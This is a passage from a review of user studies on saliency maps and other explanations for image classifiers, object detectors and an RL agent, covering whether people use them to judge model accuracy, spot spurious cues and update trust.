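Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven metrics. One of these, deletion, removes pixels from a picture, starting with those the map marks as most important, and measures how far the model's score falls. A steep fall suggests a faithful map. Another, the energy pointing game, measures how much of the map's intensity lies inside a box people drew around the object. A method can therefore do well on such metrics without giving people the best estimates of accuracy.

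Kares and colleagues also looked at whether people's estimates were better for categories with better metric scores. The pointing game gave the clearest result. Having another 10% of a map's intensity inside the box went with an estimate about 1.4 points closer to the truth for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points closer for Guided Backpropagation. This may be because the model is more accurate in categories where its maps fall on the object, and people who see such maps expect it to be accurate, but Kares and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

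For several other metrics, better scores seemed to go with worse estimates. These results call for caution because the metrics varied over only 12 categories, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not for other differences between categories. The two measures of how concise a map is, sparseness and entropy, also ranked the three methods in opposite orders. Kares and colleagues may have interpreted one of them the wrong way round. If so, some of the puzzling results would be expected.

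### Trust after visible errors

People also change their beliefs about a model's performance as they watch it succeed and fail. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, tracked these changes in 280 people who screened X-ray images of baggage with the help of an AI that looked for weapons and tools. The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. The experimenters created the errors by falsifying the AI's results for three easy bags, so that participants would notice them.

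For some participants the three errors were false alarms, in which the AI flagged a harmless object. For the others they were misses, which would be more dangerous at an airport. Participants said whether they agreed with each result and could then open the bag, which took ten seconds and showed what was inside. They saw a saliency map, two similar objects from the AI's training data, or no explanation.

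Agreement with the AI dropped sharply while it was making errors and recovered afterwards. The odds of agreeing with a wrong result were about 70% lower when the explanation was a saliency map than when it showed similar objects, and the odds of a correct final decision were about four times as high. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maps helped people see where the AI had gone wrong, while the similar objects gave them false confidence.

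The comparison with no explanation supports only the part of this interpretation about similar objects, which may have made people too willing to agree with the model. It doesn't suggest that the maps made people more careful. Among the 121 people who saw either an explanation for every bag or none at all, those shown maps agreed with the model about as often as those shown no explanation, and those shown similar objects agreed more often than either group. The accuracy of final decisions did not differ significantly between the three groups.

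Despite the three errors, participants rated the AI higher on most measures of trust at the end than at the beginning. They had just seen 24 correct results in a row, which probably helped. People who got explanations only on request ended up trusting the AI more than people who got one for every bag. Wang and colleagues think constant explanations may have tired people or made them more aware of the AI's flaws.

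Misses, the more dangerous errors, reduced trust less than false alarms did. After the three errors, people who had seen misses agreed with the AI slightly more often than people who had seen false alarms, and at the end they rated it less harmful. During the errors, the odds that people opened the bag were more than three times as high for false alarms as for misses.

The two groups saw different explanations, so this doesn't show that people forgive severe errors more easily. False alarms came with a map or similar objects that people could check against the bag, while misses came only with a sentence stating that the AI had found nothing suspicious. The false alarms may have reduced trust more because the pictures made the mistakes more obvious, or because only an alarm calls for action. An experiment would have to explain both kinds of error in the same form to separate the effect of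 severity from that of the explanation.

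## What people conclude about which features the model uses

A classifier can label images correctly for a bad reason. If it recognises wolves by the snow behind them, it will label them correctly as long as they are in snow, and the fault will not show up in its accuracy. A saliency map might expose the fault, but viewers still have to use the marked region to form a belief about the model's strategy, such as "the model relies on the snow".

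### One region, many features

As the map of the black sheep showed, one region of a photograph holds several features, and viewers cannot tell from the map which of them the model used. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a difference between "where" and "what". A viewer can know that a model uses a husky's ear without knowing whether it responds to a pointed tip or a broad base.

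A saliency map that marks an animal's ear does little to show which feature of the ear the model uses. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the model uses the ear's outline and a 30% chance that it uses the fur. The map would mark the ear in either case, so by Bayes' rule the odds should stay at 70 to 30. The map should only make her more confident that the ear matters. Her belief about which feature the model uses still comes from her prior, and people who project their own judgement onto a model will probably name the feature they would use themselves.

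The meaning of a map also depends on which classes the viewer is comparing. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a map that highlights fur texture. The map might help explain why a model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", but would be irrelevant to why the model chose "dog" over "cat".

People can more easily tell which feature the model uses when the highlighted region contains little besides one feature, as a patch of snow does. This may be why the best-known success of saliency maps involves snow.

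### Snow behind wolves

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies to see whether people would notice. They chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

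The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's labels, eight of which were correct. The classifier had mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again.

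| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students therefore named the cue only the second time they were asked. Some of them might have done so without the explanations, since they had a second look at the pictures, and being asked again may have made them think they had missed something. The study had no control group that looked twice without explanations. The students also knew about spurious cues from their courses, and 12 had already suspected the snow, though each had other guesses too.

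Three evaluators read the answers and accepted "snow", "background" or anything equivalent. That standard is sensible for finding a fault, but it let students get full marks by naming the region, without saying whether the classifier responded to snow or to anything pale near the bottom of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues' description is consistent with either.

### The picture or its caption

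Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave people a task that seems even easier. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption across the bottom. The caption always named the object for one network and was always random for another. Participants judged whether a network relied more on the picture or on the caption. Because the two occupy different places, participants could in principle tell from a map without guessing about features.

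Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk each judged one network. For each class, they saw four images with maps from one attribution method and then four with maps from another. The methods were Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. The workers rated how important the picture and the caption each were from 1 to 10, and how confident they were from 1 to 5.

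People shown saliency maps identified the more important of two features only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever the maps from one of the two saliency methods conveyed the right answer, the maps from the other did not.

The correct answers in this study are open to doubt. Kim and colleagues removed the captions and, if the network still recognised the objects, concluded that it relied mainly on the picture. But a network that has learned to use either source will also pass this test, and may still respond strongly to a caption when there is one. For cabs, people who judged the network with accurate captions thought that the caption mattered more, and they may have been partly right.

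The network trained on random captions gives clearer evidence, because its captions carried no information about the class. People still saw no difference in importance between the picture and the caption for cabs. This result doesn't show whether people misread the maps or the maps were misleading. Letters have sharp edges, so a map that marks edges will mark them whether or not the network uses them.

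*Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes a similar test, in which the more important feature was identified 72% of the time from Grad-CAM maps and 66% of the time from Integrated Gradients maps. The questions seem to have been given to an AI model as written prompts, so the results are better evidence of what the maps contain than of what people see in them.

### Learning to predict a classifier

A participant can name snow without being able to use that knowledge. Colin and colleagues therefore tested strategy beliefs by forward simulation.

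In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's labels, and most also saw a saliency map for each picture. They then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new pictures without maps. They could look back at the first five, so they had less to remember. One group saw no maps. Another saw maps of what stands out to the eye in each picture, computed without using the classifier. This tested whether highlighting alone makes people pay more attention.

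The measure of success is called utility:

utility = fidelity of people trained with maps / fidelity of people trained without maps

A utility of 1 means the maps made no difference. For example, people trained with Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of labels correctly in the three sessions, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without maps. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. Colin and colleagues combine the sessions by taking the area under the curve, which gives a utility of 1.34.

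There were three tasks:

- *Huskies and wolves.* As in the earlier study, the classifier went by the background. Half of its labels were wrong, so anyone who always named the real animal would score 50%.
- *Leaves.* The classifier told apart two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes. People had to find subtler features, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- *Foxes.* This is the fox experiment from Müller's review, in which ResNet-50 often confused the kit fox with the red fox. Again, half of the labels were wrong.

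The table shows fidelity in the last session, then utility across all three sessions. An asterisk marks methods that did significantly better than no map. Each task had about 240 participants, or about 30 per row.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9%, 1 | 78.6%, 1 | 58.8%, 1 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 61.4%, 0.95 | 80.2%, 1.02 | 48.5%, 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3%, 1.06 | 82.4%, 1.13* | 58.2%, 1.00 |
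| Integrated Gradients | 73.2%, 1.15 | 85.3%, 1.11* | 58.3%, 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0%, 1.20* | 86.3%, 1.13* | 61.4%, 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1%, 1.34* | 82.4%, 1.10 | 54.1%, 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 78.1%, 1.22* | 82.9%, 1.10 | 55.1%, 0.92 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 67.9%, 1.06 | 79.5%, 1.05 | 62.6%, 0.95 |

The husky result supports Ribeiro and colleagues' finding, and it comes from a study with a control group, which theirs lacked. People without maps learned something from the labels alone, but people with Grad-CAM maps learned far more. Grad-CAM highlights broad, blurry areas, which suits a cue that fills the background. For leaves, pixel-by-pixel methods did best, perhaps because veins and edges are thin.

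The leaf result is harder to interpret as evidence that people learned about the model. Colin and colleagues did not balance the classifier's right and wrong labels in this task, because they didn't expect participants to know any botany. If the classifier labelled most leaves correctly, people could predict its labels by learning to tell the two families apart, so the maps may have taught them about leaves rather than about the model.

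None of the methods helped with the foxes, and Colin and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that the maps were less faithful. The researchers measured faithfulness by deletion and found no pattern that would account for the failure. Some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful in the other two tasks. The second was that the maps were too complicated. The researchers measured complexity by how far a computer could compress each map. Simple maps were more useful for the huskies, but the fox maps were no more complicated than the rest.

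They favour the explanation that the maps mark a region without identifying which feature in it the model uses. They compared the regions marked for one class with those marked for the other, using a measure of visual similarity that agrees well with human judgement. The maps helped less when the regions looked more alike, and for the foxes the regions looked very alike with every method.

This account is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across three tasks that also differ in other ways. The husky classifier followed a simple rule because its training pictures were chosen to produce one. ResNet-50's confusion of two foxes may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 pictures. A better test would vary how similar the regions are while keeping the classifier's rule equally simple. For instance, one classifier could be trained to rely on the shape of an animal's ears and another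 on whether the animal wears a collar.

### When people go by the labels

People who can see a model work may prefer other evidence to its saliency maps. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, four breeds at a time, each with the model's label and a saliency map. They rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

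Some of the models had faults. One had learned to rely on the background, and another had been trained partly on pictures the experimenters had mislabelled. The table shows the median ratings by attribution method.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also firmly rejected a model whose last layer the experimenters had reset to random values, and one that had to label breeds missing from its training. In all three cases of firm rejection, they mostly gave the model's wrong labels as their reason. The maps would have been a poor guide to mislabelled training data anyway, because Adebayo and colleagues found that they looked much the same whether a model had been trained on the right label for a picture or the wrong one.

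The maps offered useful evidence of only one fault, a model's reliance on the background, and most participants noticed it. With each attribution method, a majority said the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. But their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model.

People have good reason to give labels more weight than maps. A wrong label proves that the model makes mistakes, but a map may look odd because the model uses a helpful feature, such as the rails under a train, or because the attribution method is inaccurate. Labels are also easier to check, at least for people who know dogs. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely on labels less in a field where they have no expertise. But labels do little to reveal a spurious cue if it appears with the right class in every picture the viewer sees, because the model will then label them all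 correctly.

### Cues that nobody is looking for

People who suspect that a model uses a particular cue can check whether the saliency map marks it, but those with no particular cue in mind have a harder task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this difference with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The experimenters warned one group, but not the other, that the model might rely on spurious cues.

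As before, participants rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5. They saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the labels. One of the other kinds, TCAV, measures how strongly a concept affects the score for a class. The user defines the concept by supplying pictures that share it, such as X-rays that show a hospital's tag. The other kind lists the training pictures that most influenced a decision. The table gives the median ratings.

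| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues compared the ratings for each explanation with those for labels only. They report that people who were not warned did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any explanation, and that people who were warned rejected it only when they used TCAV. They conclude that people cannot rely on saliency maps to find a spurious cue.

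Without a warning, people who saw maps gave the faulty model a median rating one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only labels rated the two equally. The maps may therefore have raised some doubt about the faulty model, though not enough for people to reject it. The warning lowered TCAV users' median ratings of both models by one point, which put the faulty model below the midpoint of the scale, but it did not widen the difference between the models. This could equally reflect general suspicion or better detection, and medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show which.

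The experimenters also examined the maps without participants. For a model that estimates bone age from hand X-rays, they added a cue, a hospital tag, to every training image of a child before puberty. They classed a model as faulty if adding the cue to a new image changed the model's prediction to the class paired with that cue more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then compared maps by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

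When an X-ray had the tag, the faulty model's maps resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, with a similarity of 0.65–0.81 depending on the method. A developer who suspected the tag could therefore confirm that suspicion. But the sound model's maps also marked the tag to some extent, with a similarity of 0.46–0.61 to the ideal map, so a suspicious developer might reject a sound model.

Adebayo and colleagues treat this as a false alarm. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, a 2025 study of sound recordings, suggests another interpretation. The researchers added coughs to recordings used to train a model that recognises emotions in speech. The explanations located the coughs well, but they also gave a cough some importance for a model trained on clean recordings. The study calls this reasonable, since a sound that is rare in a model's training data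 may well affect its score. The same could be true of the tag. A cue can shift a score without changing the label, and a map that marks such a cue is faithful, but it doesn't justify a viewer's conclusion that "the model relies on this".

Without a suspect, a developer has to come across the cue by chance. For a map to reveal it, three things must happen: the developer looks at a picture that contains the cue, computes the map for the class that goes with it, and realises that the marked feature doesn't belong to the task. If a share c of the pictures contains the cue, the chance of seeing it at least once among n pictures is

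1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If a tag appears on 2% of X-rays, someone who inspects 20 maps has a 33% chance of seeing it, and would need to inspect about 150 for a 95% chance. Choosing only X-rays from the class associated with the tag would help, but a person who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to choose that class.

A saliency map can't mark a cue that is missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a model that learned to use an artificial red patch. The model mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow, and the Grad-CAM map for that picture showed no patch. The researchers found the cause by identifying the training picture that most influenced the error and mapping which part of it mattered.

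Some cues are hard to recognise even when they are present. Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on a blurred background, and none of the attribution methods reliably revealed this. Even a perfect map would have had limited use, because it would highlight the background without showing which of its features the model used. The background also contains grass, sky and colour, so a reader could conclude that the model uses the scenery rather than the blur.

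Researchers disagree about whether maps contain enough information to expose an unknown cue. Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty bone-age model with the sound one on X-rays without the tag. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure such differences and argues, against Adebayo and colleagues, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. The two positions are compatible if a computer can detect a difference that a person can't interpret. A developer usually has no sound model for comparison, and when an X-ray has no tag, a difference in the map doesn't identify the tag as the cue.

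### Explanations that name the feature

If the problem is that a map shows which region mattered but not which property of it, a map that shows both should work better. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested maps of this kind, though for a different purpose. Their 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, watched an agent play a simple war game. The agent controlled a tank and had to attack one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. It had learned by trial and error to choose the action with the highest expected score.

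Each decision had five types of map, showing the importance of an object's health, its size, whether it was a friend or an enemy, whether it was a city or a fort, and whether it was a tank. To make them, the experimenters changed one property of one object, such as turning an enemy into a friend, and coloured the object by how much the expected score changed, regardless of whether it rose or fell.

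The other kind of explanation was a set of bars, each showing the agent's prediction for one of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or damage to friendly ones. The agent's expected score was the sum of these predictions. Some participants saw maps, some saw bars, some saw both and a control group saw neither. At each decision point, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

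The experimenters scored these descriptions, giving 25% for each of four main ideas: that the agent acted consistently, tried to maximise its score, attacked enemies instead of friends, and preferred large, healthy targets. Extra insights and mistakes changed the score slightly.

Only the group that saw both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), by an estimated 23 points based on the published variances. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who saw bars scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), and people who saw maps showed a similar but less certain advantage (p = 0.086). If scores varied about equally in all groups, the advantage was roughly 14 points for bars and 10 for maps, which add up to about the difference for the group that saw both. Each explanation may therefore help on its own, and the groups that saw only one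 may have been too small to show a significant benefit.

People seem to have learned different things from the maps and the bars. All eight participants who noticed that the agent overestimated future penalties for attacking friends had seen the bars. This flaw was in the value the agent gave to an outcome, which a map of important objects cannot show. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, 10 had seen maps. This is weak evidence that the maps helped, since about half of all participants saw them.

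Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions. At three of them, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the control group best. At one of these decisions, a control participant correctly chose the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) also report in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* that people who saw bars found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps. Similarly, Alqaraawi's participants named more specific features with maps but predicted only slightly better.

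Recent work on image models also tries to identify the features that saliency maps leave unspecified. *DEXTER* (2025) generates pictures that strongly activate a class and describes in words what they have in common. For the class "dog sled" in a version of ResNet-50, none of the five most important features included a sled. A saliency map could suggest this only one photograph at a time. In a study, 100 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether such explanations matched what the classifier attended to, and whether the match was in perceptual features, such as shape, texture and colour, or in context and meaning. A map leaves these distinctions open, but the participants were judging a match, which is easier than discovering a feature.

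*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses models that make decisions through a set of separate concepts. In six sessions, computer science students went through the concepts and marked those they considered spurious. People can find a spurious cue this way without knowing about it beforehand, because they only have to recognise it in a list. This works only if the cue is listed as its own concept.

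Bilgiç and colleagues ran a user study of saliency maps for vision-language models. They showed 200 people maps computed from a hidden word and asked them which of the two or more objects in the picture the word named. The task tests whether a map points to the right object, so someone could answer every question correctly without knowing whether the model recognised a cat by its ears, its fur or the sofa underneath it.

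## From single cases to a general picture of the model

A viewer who has worked out why a model labelled one image as it did must still decide which other images that reason applies to. The Bayesian account of how a saliency map changes a viewer's prediction covers one image at a time and doesn't explain how she applies what she learned to the next. To form a general picture of the model from separate maps, she has to remember earlier cases, find what they have in common, and allow for how those cases were chosen.

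Finding what several saliency maps have in common is harder for photographs than for tables of data. In a table of loan requests, income is always in the same column, so a reader can scan down it. In street scenes, a wheel appears in different places and at different sizes and angles, so the viewer has to name each marked region before comparing two maps. If she remembers one as "the wheel" and another as "the lower half of the car", she may miss that the model used the same feature both times.

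### What a handful of maps can reveal

Even if a viewer remembers every map, her picture of the model depends on which cases she sees. Suppose a spurious cue decides 5% of a model's outputs, and the map clearly marks the cue in each of those cases. Using the same formula as for the hospital tags on X-rays, ten randomly chosen maps have about a 40% chance of including at least one such case, and 32 maps have an 81% chance.

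A single map that highlights a cue may look like a fluke, so the viewer probably needs to see two before she suspects a pattern. If the cue decides 5% of outputs, her chance of seeing at least two is only 9% with ten maps and 48% with 32. Seeing none doesn't rule out a common cue either, since one that decided a quarter of all outputs would be absent from ten random maps about 6% of the time.

Developers and experimenters seldom choose maps at random, because errors are more instructive than successes. Suppose the model mislabels 10% of pictures, and the cue determines 30% of the wrong labels and about 2% of the correct ones, or about 5% of all labels. A set of five errors and five correct labels then has an 85% chance of including at least one case of the cue. But the cue will appear in about 16% of the maps in such sets, so a viewer who assumes her set is representative will think the cue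 is about three times as common as it is. To correct for this, she would need to know how the developer chose the cases and how often the model errs.

### Training people on a vehicle detector

Qi and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people form a general picture of a model from separate cases. Their 68 participants, aged 18 to 30, first found the vehicles in street scenes themselves. They then clicked on the objects they thought YOLOv5s would detect, and judged whether covering part of a vehicle would change the model's output.

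Participants then trained on 32 pictures, in which coloured boxes marked the detector's hits, misses and false alarms. One group could also switch to a saliency map of each picture, made with FullGrad-CAM++, a gradient-based attribution method for object detectors. Afterwards, everyone repeated both tasks on new pictures.

The pictures came from a collection of unusual objects on real roads. The experimenters chose sets with about as many hits as errors, and about as many misses as false alarms. The detector therefore found roughly two thirds of the vehicles in each set (its recall), and roughly two thirds of the objects it marked were vehicles (its precision).

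The table shows how people changed after training. Partial η² is the share of the variation that training accounts for after excluding other effects. The last column gives the p-value for a difference between the groups with and without maps.

| | Change after training | F(1, 66) and p | Partial η² | Difference due to maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of false alarms guessed | Rose | 29.35, p < .001 | .308 | p = .288 |
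| Share of false alarms predicted | Rose | 14.59, p < .001 | .181 | p = .845 |
| Telling hits from misses | None detected | 1.38, p = .244 | .020 | p = .533 |
| Judging the effect of covering a part | Improved | 7.17, p = .009 | .098 | p = .713 |
| Match between predicted recall and own recall | Fell | 6.87, p = .011 | .094 | p = .300 |
| Match between predicted precision and own precision | Fell | 19.47, p < .001 | .228 | p = .851 |
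| Match between predicted and actual recall | None detected | 0.61, p = .439 | .009 | p = .798 |
| Match between predicted and actual precision | None detected | 0.86, p = .375 | .013 | p = .158 |

People with and without maps learned much the same things. Both groups got better at predicting false alarms and at judging which covered parts would matter, but neither got better at telling which vehicles the detector would miss. The experimenters had calculated that 34 people would be enough to detect a medium difference between the groups. The study had twice that many, so a large benefit from the maps is unlikely, though a small one could have been missed.

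The improvement on false alarms may be smaller than it looks. Qi and colleagues scored participants on the share of the detector's false alarms they clicked on, with no penalty for clicking on objects the detector had correctly ignored. Participants clicked on more non-vehicles after training, which would have raised their scores even if they chose at random. The study also had no group that repeated the tasks without training, so practice may account for some of the gains.

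At the system level, people stopped assuming that the detector performed as they did, but their predictions of its performance became no more accurate. Both comparisons use cosine similarity, which ignores the overall level of the numbers. Suppose the detector finds all the vehicles in one picture, half in another and none in a third. Someone who predicts that it finds all of them every time and someone who predicts half every time both get a similarity of 0.77, although half is the correct average. The result shows that people did not learn in which pictures the detector does well. They may still have learned roughly how well it does overall, which this measure would not detect.

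### Whether people already look at the right features

Qi and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes and summarised each person's gaze with a hidden Markov model, a statistical description of which regions they looked at and in what order. Some people explored a wide area around the centre of the scene, and others focused along the horizon, where vehicles usually are. During training, the groups with and without maps looked at similar places (p = .921). People with maps moved their eyes a little more predictably, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .053).

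After training, both groups' eye movements became less predictable while they guessed what the detector would find (p = .003). Qi and colleagues interpret this as a more adaptive way of looking. People whose gaze changed more in this way tended to improve more at predicting false alarms and to move further from assuming that the detector's precision matched their own. But their understanding of its actual precision tended to get worse (p = .011). These associations are weak, each accounting for 7% to 9% of the differences between people. They suggest that some participants stopped assuming the detector was as precise as they were, but didn't learn how precise it actually was.

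The researchers think the maps had no effect because people already attend to the features the detector uses. To check this, they treated people's gaze as a saliency map and measured its faithfulness by deletion, starting where people had looked most. Gaze did not differ significantly in faithfulness from the real saliency maps in either task (p = .960 and p = .942). Gaze and the maps also tended to score well on the same pictures, with correlations of .79 for the clicking task and .53 for the covering task.

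In a 2023 study, Liu and colleagues adjusted saliency maps to resemble human gaze. The adjustment made the maps more faithful for object detectors but less faithful for image classifiers, which could explain why maps have helped people predict classifiers' behavior.

This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't settle it. A difference that is not statistically significant may still exist, and the correlations could come from the content of the pictures. If a scene contains one large car, any map that highlights the car may score about the same, even a plain silhouette. A comparison with silhouettes would show how much of the match between gaze and saliency maps comes from the pictures.

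People's judgements about the effects of covering a vehicle improved, although their gaze became no more faithful (p = .420). If they were already looking at the right features, it is also unclear what they learned. Perhaps they learned how much of a vehicle could be covered before the detector missed it, which would not show in where they looked. Looking in the right places did not help them tell hits from misses either. The maps were little help with this because, as Qi and colleagues point out, they typically mark nothing on an object that the detector missed.

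A simpler explanation is that saliency maps add less information to an object detector's output than to a classifier's. A classifier gives only a label, so a map adds the location of the evidence. A detector also draws a box around each object, which already gives viewers most of that information. This would explain why maps helped Alqaraawi's participants but not these, without assuming that people and detectors use the same features within the box.

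Qi and colleagues tested only vehicles. A study of pedestrians could help show whether shared attention or the boxes make saliency maps redundant for vehicles. *Humans vs. AI in Detecting Vehicles and Humans in Driving Scenarios* (2023) compared people with the same detector, YOLOv5s. For vehicles, the detector performed as well as human experts and relied on features similar to those that people with a focused gaze attended to. For pedestrians, it performed much worse than people, and the similarity was low. If shared attention explains the redundancy, maps should help people predict the detection of pedestrians. If the boxes explain it, maps should add little for either vehicles or pedestrians. Qi and colleagues propose explanations that adapt to what the viewer already believes.

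### Understandable errors and the overall verdict

In user studies with handwritten digits, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021, *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*) found that explanations affected only how people perceived a classifier's errors. The explanations were examples from the training data, not saliency maps. Qi and colleagues cite this earlier work as evidence that understanding single cases does not always lead to understanding the whole system.

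The same group had published two experiments of this kind a year earlier. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) showed 349 people digits that a neural network had classified. Some participants saw each digit with the three training images closest to it by the network's own weighting of features. When the network classified a 6 as a 0, for instance, the examples were zeros that looked like sixes. The others saw three unrelated digits. Everyone rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each classification was correct.

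In one experiment, people rated wrong classifications 1.82 on average with explanations and 1.62 without them. In the other, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. Ratings of correct classifications barely differed. The explanations had no significant effect on trust in the system or satisfaction with it. Only one of the experiments measured ratings of the system's overall correctness, and the explanations had no significant effect on those either.

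The higher ratings are doubtful evidence of better understanding. People who saw examples rated wrong answers as slightly more correct, which is a worse result if the aim is to spot errors. Participants may have meant that the mistakes were understandable. If so, they had good reason to leave their overall opinion unchanged, because understandable errors still count as errors and participants had seen how many there were.

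The system's error rate had a much larger effect than the explanations. Trust was much lower when the system was wrong 30% of the time than when it was wrong 3% of the time, but hardly fell further at 60%. The error rate also changed how people judged single cases. Wrong classifications received an average rating of 1.23 when 3% of the outputs were wrong, 1.93 at 30% and 1.99 at 60%. The 1.23 should be treated with caution because 3% of about 30 digits is a single error, and the rating may depend on which digit it was.

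### The order in which people see strengths and weaknesses

People's picture of a system can also depend on which cases they see first. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, gave people a tool that searched cooking videos for actions, objects and locations. Participants used it to check whether kitchen staff followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four of the rules involved things the tool recognised reliably, and four involved things it often missed or confused. One group saw the tool's strengths first, and the other saw its weaknesses first.

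About half of the 110 participants also saw explanations for the search results. These showed the segments of video the model had relied on, the combinations of action, object and location it had detected there, and its confidence in each part. Like a saliency map, they mark where the evidence lies, but they mark times in the video rather than areas of the picture.

People who saw the weaknesses first underestimated the tool's accuracy on things it recognised well (p < .05), and they were less confident in these estimates. People who saw the strengths first made more mistakes about the kitchen rules (p < .05), which Nourani and colleagues attribute to relying too much on the tool. Both effects are modest, each accounting for about 6% of the variation. The order did not significantly affect estimates for things the tool recognised poorly.

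Order should make no difference to a viewer who follows Bayes' rule and treats each case as a separate piece of evidence. However, participants chose their own searches, so the two groups did not necessarily see the same evidence. Those who saw the weaknesses first also reported using the explanations less. A bad first impression may therefore have made people look at the explanations less, as well as affecting how they judged what they saw.

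Explanations did not correct these impressions. Participants also predicted whether the tool would match each of 12 video frames to a search. They were right 59.9% of the time if they had seen explanations and 60.1% if they hadn't, or about seven frames out of 12, when guessing would give six. Yet those who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions, and they had made fewer searches for each rule. The explanations may have answered their questions sooner, but searching less also left them with fewer cases from which to build a general picture.

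Timing matters in other settings too. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a system, while later errors did so only temporarily. Viewers may therefore think better of a model if they see its most convincing saliency maps first than if they see the same maps in another order, though none of these experiments tested saliency maps.

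### Slow revision and carried-over opinions

People may also revise their overall opinion of a model too slowly, whatever order they see the cases in. In a 2026 experiment by Biswas and colleagues, which did not test saliency maps, people changed their estimates of an AI's accuracy about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. They also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next.

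To work out the Bayesian change, Biswas and colleagues asked people at the start of each task how likely the AI was to be right. They also asked what people would think if its next answer turned out to be right, and if it turned out to be wrong. From these replies they calculated S, the number of imagined past cases that the opening estimate was worth. After answer number t, the estimate should change by

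(result − Bayesian estimate so far) / (S + t)

where the result is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

For example, someone might start at 70% and go up to 73% after a right answer or down to 63% after a wrong one. Her S is 9, so a wrong first answer should lower her estimate by 70/10, or 7 points. On average, participants moved 0.52 times as far as the formula required, which here means 3.6 points. If the AI gets three of its first ten answers right, Bayes' rule would put her at 49%, but at the participants' average rate she would end at about 59%. Much of the remaining distance from the true 30% comes from the strength of her initial belief, since following Bayes' rule exactly would still leave her 19 points too high.

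The benchmark depends on people's statements about how they would react, so the finding is partly that they changed their beliefs less than they had said they would. Errors in these imprecise statements would push the measured ratio below 1 even if people were good Bayesians. The ratio stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 when Biswas and colleagues varied the rules for accepting statements, but this does not remove the problem.

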